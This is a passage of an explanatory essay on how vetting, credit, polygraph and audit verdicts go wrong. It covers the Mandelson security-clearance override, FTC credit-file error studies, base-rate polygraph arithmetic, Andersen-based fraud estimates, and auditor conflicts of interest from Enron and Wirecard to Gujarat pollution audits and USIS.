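Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, had trouble finding out even what the measures were. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she told the House of Commons she could find no documents about them. She had found that Collard made some notes from the summary in September 2025, long after the decision. The Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026), a third volume of official papers, came out in November, and its contents list includes emails Collard exchanged on 30 January 2025. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), published the same day, she was still asking which meetings Mandelson had to stay out of and what information officials had withheld from him.

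The government has also declined to say what the final verdict was. In August 2026 an opposition MP, Mike Wood, asked which of five possible results Mandelson's application had produced: clearance, clearance with aftercare, clearance with restrictions, refusal, or refusal leading to a review. In UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), the minister cited a policy of not commenting on individual personnel matters and pointed to the papers already published. By then the Foreign Office had confirmed in writing what UKSV recommended. Some information also remains unpublished because the police, who are investigating, have asked the government to withhold some documents. Little (2026) told Parliament in November that the police had agreed to the release of some of these, but not all.

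### Reading the summary and recording the override

The Foreign Office's written answers support both sides about what UKSV advised. Robbins was right that UKSV considered the case borderline, and UKSV also called for robust risk management. But "leaning against" understated a recommendation to deny clearance. The form offers "approved with risk management" as a separate choice, so the vetting officer could have recommended more or less what the Foreign Office later did, and chose not to. Robbins would have seen that if he had looked at the form.

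He could have read the whole summary in perhaps twenty minutes. The rules seem to have allowed it, since Little said that the Foreign Office, as the decision-maker, could ask for any of the material behind a case. But officials were used to working without it. Robbins said the only UKSV documents he had seen in his career were those he had filled in himself. Collard couldn't remember seeing a vetting summary before September 2025.

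Robbins said he considered asking for the file after Mandelson's sacking, and that the Cabinet Office at first wanted a national security justification. Little found no record of that request, but she found that the Foreign Office's security team asked for vetting documents on 15 September 2025 and received them the same day, apparently without giving a reason.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Formally the security team did, and Robbins described his own part as a "sense check". But he also said that he was accountable, and the Foreign Office wrote that he had taken full responsibility. He hadn't read the summary, and he relied on a briefing from someone who hadn't read it either. Requiring whoever takes responsibility for an override to read the recommendation first, and sign to say so, would have added very little work here.

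The Foreign Office doesn't have full figures on how often it departs from UKSV's advice, but it told the committee that this was "unusual but not exceptional – more than one a month". Some of those decisions may have been stricter than UKSV advised, since Robbins, who heard vetting appeals, said he had sometimes rejected advice that he be more lenient. When an MP asked how many people across government had taken up vetted roles against UKSV's recommendation in the last five years, the reply in Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026) contained no number.

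Without a count of how often departments overrule UKSV's advice, nobody can check whether people cleared against that advice cause more trouble than everyone else. If they don't, UKSV may be too strict, and if they do, the departments may be overconfident about managing risks. A count by department, direction and year wouldn't reveal anyone's private life, at least where the numbers aren't tiny.

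American agencies can also clear someone despite a serious concern by granting a waiver, which their guidelines allow only when the benefit clearly outweighs the security concern. Another agency doesn't have to accept a clearance granted with a waiver. A later reader who sees the waiver label can tell that somebody made an exception, but not what the concern was.

### Should the recommendation bind?

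The case for letting departments decide is that UKSV assesses a person, while the department also knows the job. The department can, for example, keep an ambassador out of certain meetings or restrict what he sees. Robbins said his security team had long experience of the kinds of risk that UKSV had found. If a refusal were binding, the government could lose a useful person in a borderline case over a risk it could have contained.

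On the other hand, the department needs the post filled. Robbins described "constant chasing" from the Prime Minister's office, which he said only wanted to know when the clearance would come through, never whether it would. Collard felt the pressure too. Both denied that it affected their judgement, and Robbins pointed out that blaming the pressure would have made his life easier. Little had seen no documents that formally confirmed the pressure. Robbins conceded that refusing clearance at that stage would have caused "a real problem" for the government and the country. He and Collard may well have resisted the pressure, but an outsider can't judge that from a record that leaves out the risks.

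The government has moved towards binding verdicts, at least for now. It suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV on 17 April 2026 and later extended the suspension to all departments, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026) of a letter dated 2 June. Little said that under the original pause a department could not "take a different view to UKSV". Read literally, that would also stop a department from refusing someone UKSV wanted to clear, which seems odd for a security measure.

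Another change requires political appointees to diplomatic posts to pass vetting before the government announces their names. Robbins believed that he would have reached the same decision about Mandelson under this rule, but that his team would have worked without the pressure. The change should also help people who can't see the file, since a clearance means more when the government could have refused it without embarrassing itself in front of an ally.

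The suspension lasts until Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, completes a review of the vetting system and the Mandelson case. The UK Government's *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) describes it as a "short review" commissioned by Starmer. Parliament heard about it on 20 April. Fulford reports to the head of the civil service and the security minister, and the public will get only a summary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The government had not published the findings by 26 November, when Thornberry called their absence "a real barrier to progress".

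Her committee, the Foreign Affairs Committee, published its own report, *The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British Ambassador to the United States* (2026), on 9 July. The committee's *Mandelson report* (2026) describes the government's reply, which accepts several recommendations about checks on public information. When the Foreign Secretary or Prime Minister proposes someone for a direct appointment, the Foreign Office will search open sources, discuss any risks with the candidate and advise ministers on how to manage them. The government did not respond to the recommendations on security vetting, which it left for Fulford, and it has yet to settle whether ministers will be told when UKSV recommends a refusal.

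## How often are sealed verdicts wrong, and how can anyone find out?

The Foreign Office could count how often it overrules vetting advice. It is much harder to count how often a clearance was a mistake, because someone would have to know which of the cleared people were untrustworthy, and few people are allowed to open the files that might show it. Audits and credit scores have a similar problem. Researchers have worked around it by asking people to check their own files, by calculating errors from a test's accuracy, and by using a scandal that led people to re-examine old verdicts.

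### Letting people check their own files

Americans can read their own credit files, so credit scoring is the easiest place to start. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most American adults. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, spent about a decade studying how accurate these files are. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) describes how a file becomes a score:

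1. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other sources send records to the bureaus. They do this voluntarily, so some debts never appear.
2. The bureau works out whom each record belongs to, using the name, address, birth date and Social Security number. These numbers are often missing or mistyped, so the bureau may accept a record with the wrong number if the other details match well.
3. The bureau groups the records into a file. It covers loans and cards, debts that have gone to collectors, public records such as bankruptcies, and requests from lenders to see the file.
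4. A formula turns the file into a number. Its designers look at old files, see which borrowers later failed to repay, and give weight to whatever predicted it, such as missed payments.

Designers of credit scores often set the scale so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that number is 20, and that among borrowers with a score of 660, 30 repay for every one who defaults. At 680, 60 would repay for every one who defaults. A mistake that lowers someone's score by 20 points would therefore make them look about twice as likely to default. A lender might have reported an on-time payment as late, or a credit bureau might have put a stranger's debt in the file.

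For its main study, the FTC invited a random sample of people with credit files, and 1,001 took part. Each reviewed their credit reports, usually one from each bureau, with a helper who looked for possible mistakes. The FTC encouraged them to dispute any mistake that could affect their score, through the same legal process other consumers use. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, then recalculated the scores.

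Of the 1,001 people, 262 (26%) disputed at least one item. The bureaus changed at least one report for 206 people, or 21% of the sample, and changed every disputed item for 97 people (9.7%). The corrections changed the credit scores of 129 people (13%). For 52 people (5.2%), the score rose enough to put them in a lower-risk band for car loans, in which lenders tend to charge less interest.

Most of the mistakes did little damage. More than half of the 129 people had their scores change by less than 20 points, and the FTC announced that about one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points. But the bureaus hold files on about 200 million people, so if the sample was typical, about 800,000 people would have a change that large.

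The FTC's sample may not have been typical, since only 3.9% of the people it invited took part. The FTC found that participants resembled non-participants in most ways that matter for credit scores, and it expected any bias to be modest. PERC (2017), a report by a research group, compares the FTC's results with those of the group's own study. Scores rose after disputes in 6.6% of the files in the FTC's study and 3.1% of those in PERC's.

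A bigger difficulty is that the FTC relied on the bureaus to confirm the mistakes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates them, later looked at how Equifax handles disputes. According to its *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax usually reduced a complaint to one or two numeric codes and sent them to the lender, along with any documents it had accepted. The lender replied with a two-digit code, and in the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the answer without review. It also sometimes deleted an account whether or not the lender had confirmed it. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings, which cover one bureau and later years than the FTC's study. Still, they suggest that a bureau can leave a real mistake in place or delete a genuine debt.

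In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC went back to 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. It found that 37 now accepted that their file was right, while 84 still thought at least part of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. The 37 who changed their minds are a reminder that people make mistakes about their own files too. The share of people with a damaging mistake in at least one report may therefore lie between the 9.7% whose disputes all led to changes and the 26% who disputed something.

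Checking a credit file doesn't help much when the error is in the software that produces the score. The CFPB found that coding errors had caused Equifax to send lenders wrong scores for several hundred thousand people. The investigation covered problems that Equifax had disclosed from 2022 onwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Equifax to Pay $15 Million Over Flawed Credit Report Probes* (2025). A borrower with an accurate file could have checked every line without learning that the lender had the wrong score. Catching this kind of error requires recalculating the scores, which outsiders can't do because the formulas are trade secrets.

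Complaint numbers have become very hard to interpret as a measure of errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). About 5.8 million of them concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In 2019 there were a little over 150,000 such complaints. Another law firm's review, Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), traces most of the increase to the period after January 2023. Monthly complaints rose from about 70,000 then to more than 460,000 by October 2025.

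Credit files can't have become nearly forty times less accurate in six years. The CFPB says that some users abuse the complaints process and slow down legitimate cases. But in *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center opposes any change that would make it harder to complain about the bureaus, and argues that the agency appears to be responding to the industry's demands.

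The bureaus' responses to complaints are no better as a measure of how often they are wrong. ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed the federal data and found that TransUnion had for years resolved a fairly steady share of complaints in the customer's favour. That share began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025, and by October it had dropped by about half. The drop could mean that more complaints were baseless or, as ProPublica presents it, that TransUnion had less to fear from a weakened regulator. Equifax alone handles about 765,000 disputes a month, and nobody outside the company knows how many are justified.

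### Working from the base rate

Spies don't dispute a favourable verdict, so letting people read their clearance files wouldn't reveal how many spies have passed. Another approach is to calculate how many mistakes a test can be expected to make. This requires knowing the test's accuracy and the *base rate*, the share of subjects who are untrustworthy.

The best-known calculation concerns the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the US National Academies, presents a hypothetical screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies.

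It assumed that the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The agency still has to decide how suspicious someone must look to fail. The table shows the results of a strict threshold and a lenient one.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass (false passes) | Loyal employees who fail (false fails) | Loyal employees who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
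|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

Under the strict setting, the test catches most of the spies, but 1,598 loyal employees fail along with them. Someone who fails is almost certainly innocent. The general formula is

P(spy, given a fail) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate, s is the share of spies who fail and f is the share of loyal employees who fail. Here b is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is about 0.16, which gives 0.005, or one in 200.

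Suppose police give the same test, at the same setting, to a group of suspects, half of whom are guilty. With b at 0.5, the formula gives 0.83, so someone who fails is probably guilty. This difference in the share of guilty people is why a detective and a security officer can have different experiences with the same machine. If the test still caught 8 spies among the 10,000 employees, it could wrongly fail only 8 loyal people, instead of 1,598, for a fail to be equally likely to mean guilt or innocence.

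The lenient setting judges more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without testing them would be right 99.9% of the time. A pass under the lenient setting lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Even a pass under the strict setting only lowers it to about 1 in 4,200.

Some agencies seem to have used a setting close to the lenient one. The National Research Council cites 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs that the Defense Department reported in 2001, of which only 290 (3%) produced a significant response or substantive information. The committee also met officials in several agencies and came to believe that many of them treated anyone who passed as "cleared". That would be a dangerous mistake if it led them to relax other precautions.

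The committee considered 0.90 better than a polygraph could be expected to achieve in real screening. The 57 studies it drew on were mostly of mock crimes, in which liars had little to lose. The base rate is also a guess, because nobody knows how many spies the FBI has missed. The committee mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the strict setting would fail about 20,000 innocent people for every spy it caught. So the calculation gives good reason to believe that most people who fail a screening polygraph are innocent of spying, but an agency can't use it to work out how many spies it has cleared.

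A poor detector may still be useful if people believe in it. The committee thought that polygraphs probably deter some misconduct and prompt some confessions, though it found little scientific evidence on deterrence. But it concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. In 2006 the Energy Department, whose nuclear laboratories had prompted much of the debate, stopped using polygraphs to screen employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

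Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 but still passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The FBI arrested him in 1994. By then the Soviet authorities had executed several of the people he had betrayed.

### Taking advantage of a scandal

Corporate fraud is much more common than spying, so re-examining old verdicts can turn up enough cases to count. In 2002, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, forcing about a fifth of large American listed companies to find a new auditor. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used these forced changes to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

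The new auditors, journalists, and investors who profit when a share price falls all had strong reasons to examine the former Andersen clients' accounts closely. The researchers compared 353 of Andersen's former clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so companies couldn't have behaved better because they expected the scrutiny.

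In any group of companies, the rate at which fraud comes to light is the true rate of fraud multiplied by the share that someone detects. The researchers assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. It follows that

share normally detected = (rate exposed at other companies) / (rate exposed at former Andersen clients).

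For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of the other companies and at 3% of former Andersen clients, people would normally detect a third of it. The researchers tried four definitions of misconduct. The last column of the table repeats the comparison for cases that came to light in 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded and the ratio should be close to 1.

| Type of misconduct | Cases, 2001–2003 | Estimated share normally detected | Same ratio, 2004–2006 |
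|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% | Not measured |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 1.12 |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 63 | 47% | 0.63 |
| Enforcement by the markets regulator | 59 | 52% | 0.98 |

For their best estimate, Dyck and colleagues combined the top two rows, because a new auditor is more likely to find bad accounting than, say, secret price-fixing. They concluded that only a third of fraud is normally exposed, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that someone later exposed. Dividing that 3.4% by a third gives their headline figure, that 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in any one year (7% to 14%).

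If the extra scrutiny missed some fraud, then fraud was more common and less often detected than these estimates suggest. For example, if it exposed only 80% of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the estimated share of fraud normally detected would fall to about 27%, and the estimated share of companies committing fraud each year would be about 13%.

If Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, the estimate that one third of fraud is normally detected would instead be too low. If fraud was twice as common among them as at other companies, the true share would be two thirds. The researchers found no significant sign of this in eight measures of misconduct from before the collapse. The 2004–2006 comparison is also reassuring for corrected accounts and enforcement, but less so for lawsuits, where the ratio is 0.63 rather than close to 1, although there were too few cases to rule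 out chance.

The 29% estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is fragile. It implies about 7 cases among former Andersen clients and 14 among the others. Two fewer cases at the former Andersen clients would have raised it to 41%, and leaving out communications and transport companies, which Andersen audited unusually often, raises it to 59%. The figure for corrected accounts is more reliable because it barely changes when those companies are left out and rests on eight times as many cases.

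These frauds are also alleged, because the companies settled the lawsuits and no court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive investors. And a hidden fraud isn't always a false pass by the auditor. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, faced a securities fraud lawsuit for failing to tell shareholders that its revenue depended on price-fixing, although its accounts broke no accounting rule. The researchers estimate that 2.5% of large companies a year commit serious misreporting that an auditor could detect, which is probably closer to the rate of false passes than 10% is. The data end in 2005, too early to show how well the post-Enron reforms have worked.

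### Which mistakes come to light?

People look for mistakes that hurt them and rarely report ones that help them, such as a default missing from their credit file. In the FTC's study, corrections raised the score on 195 reports and lowered it on only 16, but people had mostly disputed items that counted against them. The result therefore doesn't show that credit files are biased against borrowers, and the FTC says it can't estimate how many errors made borrowers look better than they were.

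When the evidence is sealed, a mistaken rejection can stay hidden permanently. A loyal applicant who fails a polygraph never gets the job and so can't prove the agency wrong, and a borrower whom every lender rejects never gets the chance to repay. The agency and the lenders may go on believing that they avoided a bad hire or a bad loan. The effects on current employees are easier to see. The National Research Council describes a period when the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years.

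False passes are usually discovered when they cause harm. Lenders can learn from these errors because defaults are common and each one costs fairly little. A single default is weak evidence that a score was wrong, but a lender with thousands of borrowers can check whether people with a given score default as often as the formula predicts. A security agency can't improve its methods this way because it may see only a few spies in a generation, and each one can get people killed.

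Re-examining a sample of cases also reveals less when the failures are rare. If Dyck and colleagues are right about how common fraud is, perfect investigators who re-examined 500 randomly chosen large companies would expect to find about 50 committing fraud. If they re-examined 500 randomly chosen employees who had passed the lenient polygraph, they would find no spies about two times in three, even though eight spies had passed. An agency could easily mistake that result for proof that its screening works.

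The mistakes that come to light also affect how certifiers behave. An official who clears a spy can expect an inquiry, while one who turns away a loyal applicant will probably never hear about it. This gives security officials a reason to be strict, on top of the rule that they must resolve doubts in favour of national security. An auditor, by contrast, can lose business by being strict, because a company that receives an unfavourable opinion knows immediately and can go elsewhere.

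## Does the certifier end up serving whoever pays?

Outsiders rarely learn how often auditors go easy on a client to keep its business, because the evidence is in the auditors' own files. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives the clearest answer. It compares auditors' pollution readings at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with independent readings.

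### What a financial auditor does

To test a company's accounts, an auditor learns how the business makes its money and where a false figure is most likely, then checks a selection of records. They might match sales to contracts and payments, watch staff count the stock, or write directly to a bank to ask how much the company has on deposit. The auditor focuses on errors that are "material", meaning large or important enough to affect an investor's decision.

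A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This is a high standard but well short of a guarantee. If 1% of a company's invoices are fake and an auditor checks 60 of them at random, there is a 55% chance of finding no fakes. The opinion also doesn't cover whether the company is well run or a good investment, so a company that accurately reports terrible losses deserves a clean opinion.

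An auditor who isn't satisfied can qualify the opinion, declare the accounts wrong or decline to give an opinion. Often the threat is enough to make the company correct the accounts before publishing them. Investors see only the result of this negotiation, so they can't tell whether the company gave way or the auditor did.

The audited company pays for its audit partly because, if one investor paid, the others could use the audit for free. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the rating agencies too, and some AI companies pay their outside evaluators. In the US, a committee of a listed company's board chooses the auditor and sets the fee, which puts some distance between the auditor and the managers.

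### Enron and Wirecard

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million, slightly more than half of it for work other than the audit. Early the next year, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. After Enron complained about a partner who had objected to its accounting, Andersen removed that partner from the account. Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

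Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain. But the career of the partner in charge of Enron's audit depended on Enron. The models of reputation leave out this difference because they treat a certifier as a single decision-maker.

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after revealing that €1.9 billion was missing from its accounts. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for years. EY blames a sophisticated fraud, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. But on 16 and 29 March 2017, EY warned Wirecard in writing that there wasn't enough proof of some revenues from 2015 and 2016, and threatened to restrict its audit opinion, according to heise's *Wirecard scandal*. EY issued a clean opinion on 5 April.

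An accountant appointed to investigate the case later said he couldn't understand how EY could have approved the 2016 accounts, according to a court judgment reprinted in WPK Magazin (2026). He spoke of "severe failings". But this doesn't prove that EY was protecting its fees, since Wirecard may have produced convincing documents in that last week, or the auditors may have been careless.

An auditor's files might show whether it served the company that paid it. On 11 December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that auditors must let a company they audited inspect their audit files, according to the law firm SZA's briefing *Federal Court of Justice rules on auditors' duty to inform* (2026). Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who is suing EY for €1.5 billion, now has that right. The ruling doesn't directly help shareholders, because it opens the files to the company.

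About 50,000 shareholders have claimed some €8.5 billion from Wirecard's estate, which is worth only about €650 million. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ranked their claims behind those of other creditors, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, so they have a better chance of recovering money from EY. Many wanted to settle the main questions about EY in a single test case. The Bayerisches Oberstes Landesgericht (2025), a Bavarian high court, ruled that claims over EY's audit opinions for 2014 to 2018 fell outside the law on test cases. The Federal Court of Justice has upheld that ruling, as Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reported in October.

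The decision settles how investors can sue, but not whether EY owes them anything. The investors' lawyers want to resume the suspended individual lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The criminal trial of Wirecard's managers is also unfinished more than six years after the collapse, with a verdict due on 14 January, according to *WDH/Wirecard* (2026).

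### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat's environmental audits are a better guide to how ordinary audits go than scandals, which show that auditors can fail badly. In 1996 the state's High Court responded to complaints that inspectors weren't enforcing pollution limits. It ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study's category hires and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes air and water samples, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

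On paper the system had strong safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. The regulator could fine or close a plant that broke the limits.

In practice nobody trusted the audits. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and some auditors would supply a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a token review.

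Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010 about half of the plants, chosen at random, used a different system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
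3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

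The legal limit for dust in a plant's boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% were in that band and 59% were over the limit.

The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit, so the cluster in the auditors' readings can't be explained by plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires. Auditors also reported narrow passes for some plants that were very clean. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down an unremarkable number than to measure a low one. Auditors may therefore have falsified some readings to save money rather than to help a polluter.

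The reform made the auditors much more accurate. The last two rows of the table cover eight air and water pollutants, and their figures are approximate.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
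| All readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The reform cut the overstatement by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reformed system, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

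The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely changed because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants.

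This fits how the regulator punished violations. It issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's power after more than 70% of readings over ten times the limit, but after less than 10% of readings below one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, which is of borderline statistical significance. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

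The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees or repeat measurements. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began, auditors in the reformed system suddenly reported higher pollution, while the other auditors didn't. But the bonus wasn't assigned at random, so another change at the start of that year could explain the increase.

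Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. An auditor who makes up readings would accept a higher fee and keep making them up. Repeat measurements would also have less effect if plants could choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers.

### Doctors and garages

Norwegian family doctors certify whether their own patients are too ill to work, and patients can choose their doctor. Using national records, Markussen and Røed found in *The market for paid sick leave* (2017) that doctors are more lenient where they face more competition for patients, and that a reputation for leniency attracts patients.

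Brekke, Holmås and colleagues compared Norwegian doctors' decisions at their own practices with their decisions at emergency centres, where they have less reason to worry about keeping a patient. Doctors on a fixed salary were 8 percentage points more likely to certify sick leave at their own practice, and doctors paid a fee for each service were 12 points more likely. Doctors know their regular patients better, which may justify some of the extra certificates, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap is wider among doctors who earn more from keeping their patients.

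Car inspections show the same pattern. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Because the state restricted what garages could charge, leniency was one of the few ways they could compete. These results are consistent with Strausz's model, in which dividing a market between certifiers makes honesty less profitable.

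Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison because two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that the agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Can an honest auditor be biased?

A certifier may favour a client without realising it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave people the same information about a fictional company and had them play either the buyer's auditor or the seller's. The seller's auditors valued the company more highly than the buyer's did, even when the researchers asked for their private opinion and offered a reward for accuracy. This suggests that they believed their own biased estimates.

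*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a similar test on professional auditors. They were about 30% more likely to approve a company's accounting when they imagined the company had hired them than when they imagined working for an outside investor. The clients were imaginary, and an auditor on a real audit also has a reputation and a licence to protect. But if imagining a client shifts an auditor's judgement, years of working for a real one could plausibly shift it more.

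The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can overcome much of this, at least where the question has a measurable answer. Financial accounts leave more room for sincere bias, because they depend on estimates such as how many customers will fail to pay. A penalty for lying won't deter an auditor who believes a generous estimate.

### Paying by the case

A certifier can also fail when the party relying on its work pays. US Investigations Services (USIS), a private company, conducted background investigations for US security clearances. The government paid 90% of the fee when USIS submitted a case and the rest when the case closed. USIS was supposed to review each investigation for quality before submitting it, but the reviews took time and the company earned more by submitting more cases.

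The government alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012, USIS submitted at least 665,000 investigations, about 40% of its total in that period, as complete without the full review. Employees called the practice "dumping" or "flushing". Some of those investigations may have been sound anyway, and nobody knows how many led to bad clearances. Blake Percival, a former USIS manager who brought the original lawsuit, alleged that USIS hadn't investigated some of the cases at all. He said the company fired him for refusing to dump cases.

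*Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014), by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff, reports that at least 75% of senior executives' bonuses at USIS depended on revenue and earnings targets. According to the Justice Department, the chief executive set the revenue goals and the finance chief worked out how many cases USIS had to review or dump to meet them.

In April 2011, the government noticed that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports in one week, or about one every 44 seconds for each employee working a 40-hour week. USIS blamed a gap in the government's systems. USIS also held a second contract to help the government process finished cases, and the Justice Department alleged that staff avoided dumping the types of case the government was likely to check. The government paid USIS $16 million in performance awards for 2008 to 2011.

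In 2015 USIS and its parent company, which had filed for bankruptcy, settled the case by giving up at least $30 million in government payments. The Justice Department noted that the claims were only allegations and there had been no finding of liability.

The government wanted accurate investigations and could open any file, but it oversaw more than 2 million investigations a year. It could easily count finished cases and measure delays, and a company that skipped its reviews would do well on both measures.

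### Which remedies work?

Making companies change auditors regularly would limit how attached an auditor can become to one client. Andersen's collapse offers some support for this. Dyck and colleagues found that frauds came to light more often among its former clients, although their new auditors had unusual reasons to look hard. Gujarat's three-year limit is less encouraging, because plants could still choose the next auditor, which gave auditors a reason to be known as lenient. New auditors also need time to learn a large company's books. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US markets regulator argued for requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress required only a change of the partners in charge of an audit.

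Banning consulting removes some of the money that Andersen stood to lose by upsetting Enron. But auditors still earn the audit fee, and false reporting was widespread in Gujarat, where audit fees averaged less than $500. Strausz's objection also applies here, since an auditor who expects less future income has less reason to stay honest. A ban may still be sensible where consulting fees are much larger than the audit fee, but it leaves the main conflict of interest, which is that the client pays the auditor.

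There is much better evidence for random assignment and pooled pay, provided that someone also repeats part of the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost in Gujarat at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. For financial audits, they suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. This would protect auditors from dismissal but prevent companies from choosing auditors with the right expertise.

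Remeasuring chimney dust is also much easier than checking an auditor's estimate of a loan's value. The checkers need monitoring too. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

Governments could instead employ the certifiers themselves, so that no client can take its business elsewhere. But Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because people thought government inspections were failing. In the US, the Defense Department was responsible for clearance investigations before USIS grew so large. When congressional auditors checked 530 of the department's investigations in 1999, they found that the vast majority fell short of federal standards. Half had taken at least 204 days, and the rush to clear cases, which later benefited USIS, began as a response to such delays.

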